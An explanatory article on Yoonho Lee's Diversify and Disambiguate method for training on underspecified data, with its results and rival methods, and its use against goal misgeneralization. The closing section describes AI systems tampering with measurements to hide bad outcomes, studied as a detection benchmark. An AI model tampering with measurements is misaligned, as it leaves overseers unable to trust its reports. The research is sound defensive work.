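# Yoonho Lee on underspecified data, spurious features and "Diversify and Disambiguate"

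## Who Yoonho Lee is and what problem he worked on

Yoonho Lee is a machine-learning researcher finishing a PhD in computer science at Stanford University. Much of his doctoral work is about using models on data unlike their training data, especially when the training data don't determine which rule a model should learn. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, cite one of his methods for handling such training data.

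In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used photographs of cows and camels to illustrate the problem. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier, a program that assigns images to categories, can then reach perfect accuracy by recognizing either the animal or the ground. Testing on photographs held back from the same set can't distinguish these two classifiers, because both get every photograph right. They disagree only on images such as a cow in a desert, and one labelled photograph of that kind is enough to tell them apart.

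Such data are underspecified because several different rules fit them equally well, so they cannot show which rule the designers intended. The ground is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. The labelled photographs used for training are called the source data, and photographs from the setting where the model will be used are called the target data. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Lee and his co-authors studied a shift in which only the proportions of each kind of example differ. Two animals and two backgrounds make four kinds of photograph, and the source data contain only two of them.

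The point about held-out data has a short formal version. Lee and colleagues define the set of near-optimal rules as all those whose average error L(f) on the source distribution is at most some small number ε:

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

If two rules from this set each misclassify at most 1% of source images, they disagree on at most 2% of them, because with only two categories one of the rules must be wrong wherever they disagree. This limit also applies to a larger test set from the same source, but not to target data. If cows and camels in the target data each stood on grass half the time, the animal rule and the background rule would disagree on half of all images.

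The paper also gives a medical example from earlier work on chest X-rays. Many images of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, which makes it less accurate on untreated patients, the ones it is supposed to find.

### Simplicity bias

Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), fits one model by minimizing its average error on the training data. When two rules have the same average error, ERM does not distinguish between them, so the biases of the training procedure determine which one the model learns. In neural networks, the best-documented of these is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions.

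Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how strong the tendency is. Each image in one of their datasets joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Across 50,000 training images, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. After training, the team shuffled one half at a time among the images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' score to chance, while shuffling the photographs left it perfect, which showed that the networks had ignored the photographs. In a separate synthetic dataset, the networks relied on the simplest feature even though it predicted the label less well than the complex ones. These datasets are artificial, built so that "simple" has an exact meaning (the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs), and Shah and colleagues conjecture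 that the results extend to ordinary data.

An obvious remedy is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. This tends not to work because all the networks share the same training procedure and the same bias. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles can fail to remove the problem. Lee and colleagues saw something similar in a toy task with three input dimensions, where models trained from different random seeds all relied on roughly the same mix of the three.

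More data can help, though only under a condition. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. In their account a learner picks the rule p with the lowest total cost:

cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

In this formula L(p) is the number of bits it takes to write down the rule itself (a different L from the error above), N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the first term dominates and the simple shortcut wins. The intended rule overtakes it once

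N > [L(intended) − L(shortcut)] / [D(shortcut) − D(intended)]

If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down but saves a tenth of a bit per image, the savings make up for its extra length after 10,000 images. Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and networks moved between features along the path the theory predicts. They also describe the opposite danger, that with very large N a learner may rely on complicated cues about where each example came from, which can fail in a new setting.

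The same formula shows why the cow and camel case is so hard. The background predicts every training label, so the shortcut fits each label as well as the intended rule does. The denominator is therefore zero, and adding more cows on grass won't close the gap. Lee's work gives particular attention to complete correlation, which is this kind of perfect match between a spurious feature and the training labels.

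### The Waterbirds dataset

The usual test bed for spurious features is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built from two existing image collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They sorted bird photographs into waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards) and landbirds (everything else), then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, both types are split evenly between water and land.

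In 240 of the 4,795 training images, the background does not match the type of bird. The appendix to *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives the right numbers for the four groups but assigns them to the wrong birds. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land, whereas the appendix lists it as landbirds on water. Two later papers, *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), list all four groups as Sagawa and colleagues do.

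| Training images | Group in the dataset | Group according to the appendix of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3,498 | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
| 1,057 | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
| 184 | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
| 56 | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |

The slip swaps the two large groups with each other and the two small groups with each other, so the total and the count of 240 exceptions don't change.

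A rule that looked only at the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, and misclassify the other 240. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on other pictures, and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds, meaning they trained it further on this smaller dataset. With standard training, the network classified all the training images correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

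Their own remedy was to minimize the error of the worst group instead of the average error. Combined with a strong penalty on large network weights, this raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for standard training under the same penalty. The method requires a record of which group each training image belongs to, and some images in the rare groups to learn from. When the correlation is complete, the rare groups are empty. Lee and colleagues tested this case by removing the 240 exceptions from the training data. An ordinary ensemble of two networks then scored 34.8% on its worst group, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their alternative, DivDis, trains one network to give several conflicting answers on unlabelled target data and then uses a few labels to choose among them.

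### Career

Lee studied mathematics and then computer science at POSTECH, a university in South Korea, and did his alternative military service as a research scientist at two companies, Kakao and AITRICS. His dblp bibliography entry (*Yoonho Lee 0001*) lists AITRICS, in Seoul, as his affiliation before Stanford. His first listed paper, written with Seungjin Choi for the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is about meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. He was second author of the Set Transformer (2019), a network for inputs whose order does not matter, and in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on why diversity matters when learning from ensembles. He continued to pursue that interest at Stanford. He was first author of both DivDis and a study of fine-tuning, which appeared at one conference in 2023.

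ML Anthology lists Lee's work with Chelsea Finn, his adviser at Stanford, together with papers on hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) by a different Yoonho Lee, at the Korean university KAIST. dblp lists the two researchers separately.

On his homepage, as of June 2026, Lee described himself as a final-year student supported by OpenAI and the Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies (KFAS). He planned to look for academic and industry jobs in early 2027. The DivDis paper lists KFAS, Google, Apple, Juniper Networks and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as funders. Since DivDis, his interests have shifted to systems that improve through written feedback, as Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes. In March 2026 Lee still included DivDis among the selected papers on his homepage, explaining that it works at a higher level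 than single datapoints by choosing between whole models, but by June it was no longer listed.

### The workshops on distribution shifts

Lee also helped organize two editions of the Workshop on Distribution Shifts at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He joined in 2022 as one of ten organizers, who included Finn and two of the researchers behind Waterbirds, Shiori Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh (NeurIPS, 2022). The 2021 call for papers does not list him as an organizer (NeurIPS, 2021).

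The 2022 workshop had the subtitle "Connecting Methods and Applications". The organizers asked for real examples of distribution shift, methods for coping with it, studies of how shifts differ, and benchmarks. On the workshop site (NeurIPS, 2022), they welcomed applications that machine-learning researchers seldom discuss, such as education and conservation, and said that a paper describing a shift need not propose a new algorithm. The speakers also came from a range of fields. Mingsheng Long and Pradeep Ravikumar came from machine learning, Sara Beery builds computer vision for monitoring the environment, Markus Reichstein directs an institute for biogeochemistry, Erin Hartman is a political scientist, and Alicia Wassink is a sociolinguist. The workshop accepted 96 papers, including one by Lee and the six colleagues who wrote his fine-tuning study with him (NeurIPS, *Workshop on Distribution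 Shifts*).

In 2023 the workshop's subtitle was "New Frontiers with Foundation Models". Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. The earlier workshop had covered shifts from many fields, while this one focused on what foundation models had changed. The call from NeurIPS (2023) listed nine organizers. Lee stayed on, Finn and Jonas Peters had left, and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who also co-wrote the Waterbirds paper, had joined. The speakers were Peng Cui, Kate Saenko, Aditi Raghunathan (a co-author of the simplicity bias study), Hoifung Poon and Ludwig Schmidt. Only Poon, who leads biomedical AI research at Microsoft, worked mainly in an applied field. The call also listed Balaji Lakshminarayanan as a speaker, but he is not on the final programme.

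The organizers of NeurIPS (2023) grouped their questions under four headings: empirical trends, pretraining, adaptation and generation. Under empirical trends, they noted that fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several datasets in WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts, but were still substantially less accurate on shifted data than on familiar data. The adaptation question was closest to Lee's research at the time. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a foundation model on a specialized task can make it less robust, and the organizers asked why this happens and how to adapt a model without losing robustness.

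## Diversify and Disambiguate: how the method works and what its tests showed

DivDis first trains rival rules and then chooses among them. Lee and colleagues presented an early version at ICML in 2022 under the subtitle "Learning from Underspecified Data", and the final paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. The scores below date from those years and come from image and text classifiers that are small by current standards.

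### Making the set of rules searchable

The set F^ε of near-optimal rules is too large to search directly. A neural network can represent endlessly many rules that get the cow and camel photographs right, and most of the differences between them concern images that nobody will ever give it. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the developer also has a collection D of unlabelled images from the target setting. They count two rules f and g as the same if both give the same answer on every image in it:

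f ~ g if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D

A rule that goes wrong only on cows in snow no longer counts as a separate candidate if the target images contain no snow. With two labels and n target images, at most 2ⁿ distinct candidates remain. For a thousand images that is still far too many to list, so DivDis trains a handful of rules to give different answers on D. The paper justifies keeping several rules by the general principle that belief should cover all the candidates when the evidence favours none of them.

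Under this assumption, the target images need no labels, but some of them have to show cows on sand or camels on grass. If every target image paired animal and background as the source data do, the method would treat the animal rule and the background rule as the same candidate.

### Stage one: training heads that disagree

The network has a shared body, which turns an image into a list of numerical features, and several heads. A head is a final output layer that turns those features into a prediction. Each training step takes one batch of labelled source images and one batch of unlabelled target images, and adjusts the network to lower this sum:

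Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

L_xent is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. It applies to every head on the source data, which keeps them all near-optimal there. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much knowing one prediction reduces uncertainty about the other. L_reg keeps each head's mix of predicted labels on the target data close to an expected mix. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much L_MI and L_reg count.

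For two heads, the mutual information is

L_MI(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) · ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

where p(a, b) is the share of target images on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, p(a) and p(b) are each head's overall shares, and the sum runs over all pairs of answers. Suppose that both heads answer "cow" on half of the target images.

| Pair of heads | Both "cow" | "Cow", "camel" | "Camel", "cow" | Both "camel" | Disagreement | Mutual information |
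|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Exactly opposite | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |

The method penalizes mutual information between two heads' answers, which is as high when one head reverses the other's answers as when it copies them. The penalty is therefore lowest for heads whose answers are unrelated. The animal rule and the background rule are such a pair when all four kinds of photograph are equally common in the target data. A penalty that only rewarded disagreement would favour heads that give opposite answers on every target image. One head can do that by using the same feature as the other and reversing the answer, so the network learns nothing new about the animals.

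Unhelpful heads can also score 0. One that answered "cow" on every target image would be independent of any partner, which is why the objective includes L_reg:

L_reg(fᵢ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the head's own mix of labels, p(ŷᵢ), with p(y), the mix the developer expects, which defaults to the mix in the source data. A rough guess is enough, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed close to 80% even with p(y) set to 0.1. However, a head could still give both labels 50% on every target image. The code computes mutual information from probabilities, so this head would also score 0, and with balanced labels it would satisfy L_reg too. Only the training on source images, which rewards confident answers, works against this.

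In a toy task that illustrates this stage, the inputs are points on a square. The source data fill only the upper-left quarter, labelled 0, and the lower-right quarter, labelled 1, while the target data fill the whole square. Horizontal and vertical position therefore predict the source labels equally well. Two heads learned much the same rule for roughly the first 100 training steps, then separated, one using horizontal position and the other vertical. With 20 heads, the boundaries spanned the whole range of straight lines that fit the source data. A training step takes about twice the time and memory of a standard one, mainly because the network processes two batches.

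### Stage two: choosing a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose among the heads. In active querying, the method ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top m, and the method selects the head that is most accurate on those images. Random querying uses labels for a random sample of target images instead. It needs more labels, because an image on which the heads agree doesn't help to choose between them, but people can do the labelling before training starts.

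The third option needs no target labels. Grad-CAM, a visualization technique, marks the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction. Lee's team applied it to images that joined a digit to a photograph, like those Shah and colleagues had used. On a source image that both heads classified alike, one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, so anyone who knew that the photograph was the intended feature could pick the right head. This works when the competing features occupy different parts of the image, but it would be less useful for telling an object's colour from its shape.

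For random querying, the paper gives a number of labels that is enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Δ is the gap in target error between the best head and the runner-up. The proof requires every head's measured error to be within Δ/2 of its true error, which ensures that the best head has the lowest measured error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a given head's measured error falls outside that range with probability at most 2·exp(−mΔ²/2). Multiplying this bound by N, setting the result equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

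With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, m = 2(1.386 + 2.996)/0.25 ≈ 35.1, which rounds up to 36 labels. Using 20 heads raises this only to 54, but keeping two heads and narrowing the gap to 10 points raises it to 877. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 actively chosen labels in their experiments. The bound does not apply to those labels because it assumes a random sample, and they came from the images the heads disagreed on most. A head could in principle be the most accurate on those images and do worse than another on the rest. On the digit-and-photograph data, active querying found the better head with one label, and random querying found it with 32.

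### Results with complete correlation

Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on three existing benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They removed every counterexample from the source data and used the original validation images or texts, without labels, as target data. CelebA is a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 recorded attributes each. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" and "nobody" tend to accompany contradictions. Group DRO in the table is the worst-group training that the creators of Waterbirds proposed.

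| Label to predict (spurious feature) | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: mouth slightly open (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI: relation between sentences (negation) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

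The figures are worst-group accuracies. Guessing would give 50%, or 33.3% on MultiNLI, which has three labels. DivDis did best on five of the six tasks, by 7 to about 50 points, but did worse than standard training on the wavy hair task. L_reg added about five points on Waterbirds and made little difference on the first two CelebA tasks.

Most of these margins show the benefit of unlabelled target data more than a weakness in the rival methods. Lee and colleagues expected Group DRO to fail because it had no rare groups to learn from. A more informative comparison on Waterbirds applied DivDis's second stage to an ordinary ensemble of two networks. This selection raised the ensemble's score only from 34.8% to 36.0%, because neither network relied on the bird.

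The team also compared DivDis on Waterbirds and CelebA with two methods that use labelled target images directly. One was standard training with images from the missing groups added, and the other was Deep Feature Reweighting, which trains a network in the standard way and then retrains only its last layer on a set balanced across groups. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. But DivDis also used a full set of unlabelled target images, which the other two methods did not, so it saves effort only where such images are easy to collect.

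On the digit-and-photograph data, when digits and photographs were completely correlated in the source data, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy, while standard training and Group DRO did no better than chance. The advantage shrank as the team added mismatched pairs to the source data, and all the methods did about equally well once source and target data had the same distribution.

### Results on less extreme data

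On the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, which contain some counterexamples, how DivDis compares with other methods depends on how researchers choose the training settings. One strong rival, JTT ("Just Train Twice"), trains one model, then trains a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. When researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on the validation data, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% and DivDis's was 85.6%. When they chose by average accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% and DivDis's only to 81.0%. A sweep over λ₁ and λ₂ on Waterbirds suggested that held-out source data alone would be enough to tune DivDis.

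The CelebA results were much less favourable to DivDis. It scored 55.0% under both ways of choosing the settings, against 81.1% for JTT tuned with group labels and 40.6% for JTT tuned without them. DivDis therefore beat JTT only when no group labels were available for tuning, and 55.0% is a weak score for a task with two possible answers. Lee and colleagues note that the heads will not differ usefully when only one rule can reach low training loss. Counterexamples in the source data make that situation more likely, though the paper's Waterbirds score shows that the method can still work when they are present.

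The paper also tested DivDis on two medical datasets with naturally occurring shifts. In Camelyon17, the task is to classify patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal, and the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. With 455,954 labelled and 600,030 unlabelled images, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy. Of five other methods that use unlabelled data, the best, NoisyStudent, had scored 86.7% in earlier work, and the rest between 67.7% and 77.9%. This was the largest test in the paper, but two years later, in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024) still described training models to disagree on supplied target-like samples as shown only in small-scale settings.

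DivDis improved results on chest X-rays only a little. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. For patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. For patients with a drain, AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.902. That pattern fits a head that relies somewhat more on the lung and less on the drain. But the team had picked the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which a hospital could do only if it had already noticed the shortcut.

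### Diversity through input gradients

An earlier method trains diverse models without any target data. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare models by their input gradients, which record how much a prediction would change if each part of the input changed slightly. At every training image h, the method adds a penalty for each pair of models g₁ and g₂:

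δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

The product is large when both models respond to the same changes and zero when their gradients are at right angles. All models must classify the training images correctly, but their different gradients make their predictions diverge as inputs move away from those images. This method can use information about the target setting only when someone selects a model, whereas DivDis compares its heads' predictions on the target images during training.

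In a follow-up, *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) found that models could satisfy a gradient penalty without learning useful features, by each relying on one or a few isolated pixels. They therefore used unlabelled images to learn how natural images vary, and penalized gradients that point in other directions. Needing unlabelled images brings the method closer to DivDis. The two methods also measure difference in related ways. For very small random changes to an image, two models' predictions have zero mutual information if their gradients are at right angles. Teney's team applies this measure of difference around each training image, while Lee's team applies it across the whole set of target images.

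The 2021 paper also introduced a harder test with more than two rules to find. Each image is a collage of four tiles (a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle), and every tile predicts the training label. The table gives the best accuracy that any model or head reached on each tile, so it assumes that the best one for that tile is chosen afterwards.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
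|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with only that tile predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Teney and colleagues (2021), 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Teney and colleagues (2021), 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

DivDis needs enough heads for the number of features, which nobody knows in advance outside a test like this one. Even with four heads, one per tile, accuracy on the vehicle tile stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. DivDis uses fewer parameters, 3,496 for four heads against 27,152 for eight separate models, and it worked better on larger images. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their own implementation of the gradient method learned only the digit, while four heads did about as well as before. The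 follow-up by Teney and colleagues did best, averaging 84.8% over the four tiles with eight models after fine-tuning, near its ceiling of 85.5%.

### D-BAT and the choice of measure

In the same month as DivDis, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, published a method called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). It also asks for models that fit the source data and differ on unlabelled data, but it trains separate networks one after another. The first gets standard training. The second learns the same source labels while paying this penalty on each unlabelled image:

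A = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0, and so on. If the first model is 90% sure of "cow", a second model that is also 90% sure of "cow" has a loss of −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.71, and one that is 90% sure of "camel" has a loss of −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. The correct target labels are unknown, so the second model represents the worst case, a rule that fits the source data and differs most from the first. Training in sequence also keeps the simplest rule among the candidates, while training both models together tended to lose it. The drawback is that each rule needs a full network, while DivDis adds only a head.

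D-BAT produced similar kinds of results. On Camelyon17, its best model reached 93.1% accuracy with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from another hospital, compared with 80.3% for standard training. Pagliardini and colleagues also identified a failure that could affect any method of this type. If telling source images from unlabelled ones is easier than learning a new feature, the second model can learn to do that instead and disagree with the first only on the unlabelled images.

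The two teams disagreed about the measure. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure", citing the toy task with points on a square. They argued that because the horizontal and vertical rules give opposite answers on all the unlabelled points, the pair has the same mutual information as two identical rules. In their version of the task, minimizing mutual information led to a useless diagonal rule, while maximizing disagreement found the correct one.

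Their unlabelled points, however, came only from the two corners that the source data leave out. Lee's target data covered all four, and there the horizontal and vertical rules disagree on half of the points and have zero mutual information. Which measure works better depends on the mix rate, the share of target examples on which the candidate rules disagree. At 50%, mutual information favours the right pair, while D-BAT's penalty also pushes the second model to change correct answers. At 100%, D-BAT's penalty favours the right pair and mutual information penalises it. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the mix rate on image data in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, and found that DivDis did best at the 50% end and D-BAT at the 100% end. At a mix rate of 25%, the correct pair of rules has a mutual information of about 0.13, so the DivDis penalty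 pushes the heads away from the rules it is meant to find.

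## Can Diversify and Disambiguate prevent goal misgeneralization?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The usual example is CoinRun, a platform video game. An AI agent starts at the left end of a level, has to avoid monsters and lava, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In the standard version, the coin is at the right end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The rewards are underspecified in the same way as the photographs of cows on grass.

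Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a failure of capability. An agent that sees the screen with the wrong contrast may simply play badly. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of the level and on to the right-hand wall plays well, but for the wrong goal. In their formal version, R is the intended reward, R′ is a rival reward, and π^R is the policy (the way of acting) that earns the most R. A trained policy π misgeneralizes if some R′ exists for which:

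- in the training levels, π ≈ π^R ≈ π^R′
- in the new levels, π ≈ π^R′ but π ≉ π^R

Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident while moving right. They also widened the definition of goal misgeneralization beyond agents that learn from rewards. It now includes a classifier that detects snow when its designers wanted it to detect wolves, so the image tests of DivDis are relevant too.

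In their replication, they also found a simple remedy. When they spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect them anywhere. But this works only if the designers know what to vary, and Rohin Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate every relevant difference before deployment.

### Keeping every goal that fits

DivDis suggests a remedy for differences that nobody anticipated. Developers would train the system to represent several goals that fit the data, find situations in which those goals lead to different actions, and ask a person which action is right. Rohin Shah and colleagues propose much the same thing under the name "maintaining uncertainty". They cite Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over network weights, and ordinary ensembles, but not DivDis, which had appeared earlier that year. Their proposal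 needs the diversity that DivDis adds, because several models in an ordinary ensemble often learn the same shortcut.

They also note that a system that acts only when all its candidate goals agree may be too cautious to use. If ten candidate goals each departed from the intended one in 5% of situations, independently, at least one would depart from it in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of situations, and the system would not act. Averaging the candidates instead makes the result depend heavily on their initial weights. DivDis avoids both problems by requesting a few labels and then keeping one head. But if two goals agree on all the target data and diverge a year later, DivDis no longer has other heads whose disagreement could reveal the difference.

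Lee and colleagues presented DivDis as a method for classification under distribution shift. Stuart Armstrong and others at the company Aligned AI explicitly linked it to goal misgeneralization. Aligned AI works on what it calls concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, describes as safely extending a concept or goal defined in a narrow training situation to a more general one. In a 2023 paper on CoinRun, Armstrong and his colleagues list DivDis among the methods that train several models and then pick one, and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied such methods to reinforcement learning.

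*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, an earlier demonstration from the company by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, shows what the question to a person might look like. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and empty forests photographed on dark ones, and it learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier and picked out the unlabelled images on which the two disagreed most. Two of these images were enough for a viewer to see which classifier was detecting tanks. The post gives no accuracy figures. Tanks are also easy to recognize, and a person would find it harder to judge two goals that differ in some abstract way.

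### The CoinRun test

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested Aligned AI's method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), on *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The ACE agent then explored 50 of the new levels without rewards and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

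A person could then look at one high-scoring image for each candidate reward function and choose between them. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of both functions.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |
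| ACE without it ("prudent") | 65.42% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Fixed policy of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |

The last row is the most important baseline for the others, since moving right is enough to hit the coin in more than half of the levels. The standard agent beat that policy by 3.63 points and ACE beat it by 16.20. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained with true rewards on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how many of those misses come from the wrong goal and how many from the difficulty of the game.

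The result supports the general strategy more than it supports DivDis, because Armstrong and colleagues did not run DivDis. CoinRun also suits the strategy unusually well, since it has two obvious candidate goals and a few minutes of exploration produce many situations that distinguish them.

### When the goals rarely disagree

In most real settings the intended goal and its rival would agree most of the time, which is a problem for DivDis. Take two correct rules that each answer "cow" on half of the target images and disagree on 10% of them, a mix rate of 0.1. Both answer "cow" on 45% of images, both answer "camel" on 45%, and each kind of disagreement makes up 5%. Their mutual information is

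0.9 · ln(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 · ln(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.37

in natural units (nats). That is nearly three times the figure at a mix rate of 25%, and more than half of the 0.69 for two identical rules. To bring the penalty down to zero, the heads would have to disagree on half of the images. On the extra 40%, the correct rules agree, so one of the heads must be wrong. Training on the source labels pushes against such errors, because many of these images resemble source images, and the outcome depends on how much weight the developer gives to each term.

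Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, prove that the correct pair minimizes the DivDis penalty at only one mix rate:

r* = p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)

Here p₁(0) is the share of target examples on which the first rule answers 0, and so on. If both rules give each answer half the time, r* is 0.5. It is lower when one answer is much more common than the other. If both rules answer "cow" on 90% of images, r* is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18. A low mix rate therefore doesn't always make the method fail, but a developer would need to know both the mix rate and the balance of answers to tell whether it will.

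Their paper also gives a loss function for ACE, which the CoinRun paper had described only as proprietary. ACE ranks the target examples by how likely the heads are to disagree on them, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only the top-ranked ones. The developer determines how many examples to use by setting a lower bound on the mix rate. If the bound is no higher than the true rate for each kind of disagreement, the correct pair of heads minimizes the loss.

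Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. DivDis again did best at 0.5. ACE with a bound of 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, while ACE with a bound of 0.5 did poorly at mix rates below 0.5. ACE's performance therefore depends on the choice of bound, and their procedure for estimating it uses a threshold they call somewhat ad hoc. The comparison also comes from ACE's developers, who have a patent pending and some funding from Aligned AI.

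On the ordinary Waterbirds data, DivDis and ACE differed most in how cleanly they learned the unintended rule, which was to classify the background. DivDis classified birds with 91.0% average accuracy and ACE with 92.8%, but their other heads classified the background with 72.9% and 90.7%. This difference matters mainly when a person has to inspect the heads and understand what each one is for, rather than just pick the best bird classifier. A head that mixes two rules is hard to recognize as either.

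### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried DivDis on measurement tampering detection, a task closer to alignment. An AI system acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted data, but in the untrusted data the system may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. About 10% of the untrusted data are fake successes. Two rules fit the trusted data, "the outcome was good" and "the measurements look good", and the detector needs to learn the first.

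The team used two existing datasets, one about a diamond in a vault and one of generated stories, with small language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They scored each method by AUC, which here measures how well it ranks real successes above fake ones. The best method trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to recognize when the measurements contradicted each other. It scored 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond data. DivDis beat both simple baselines on each dataset but did worse than ACE, particularly on the stories. This fits the theory, since fake successes are rare.

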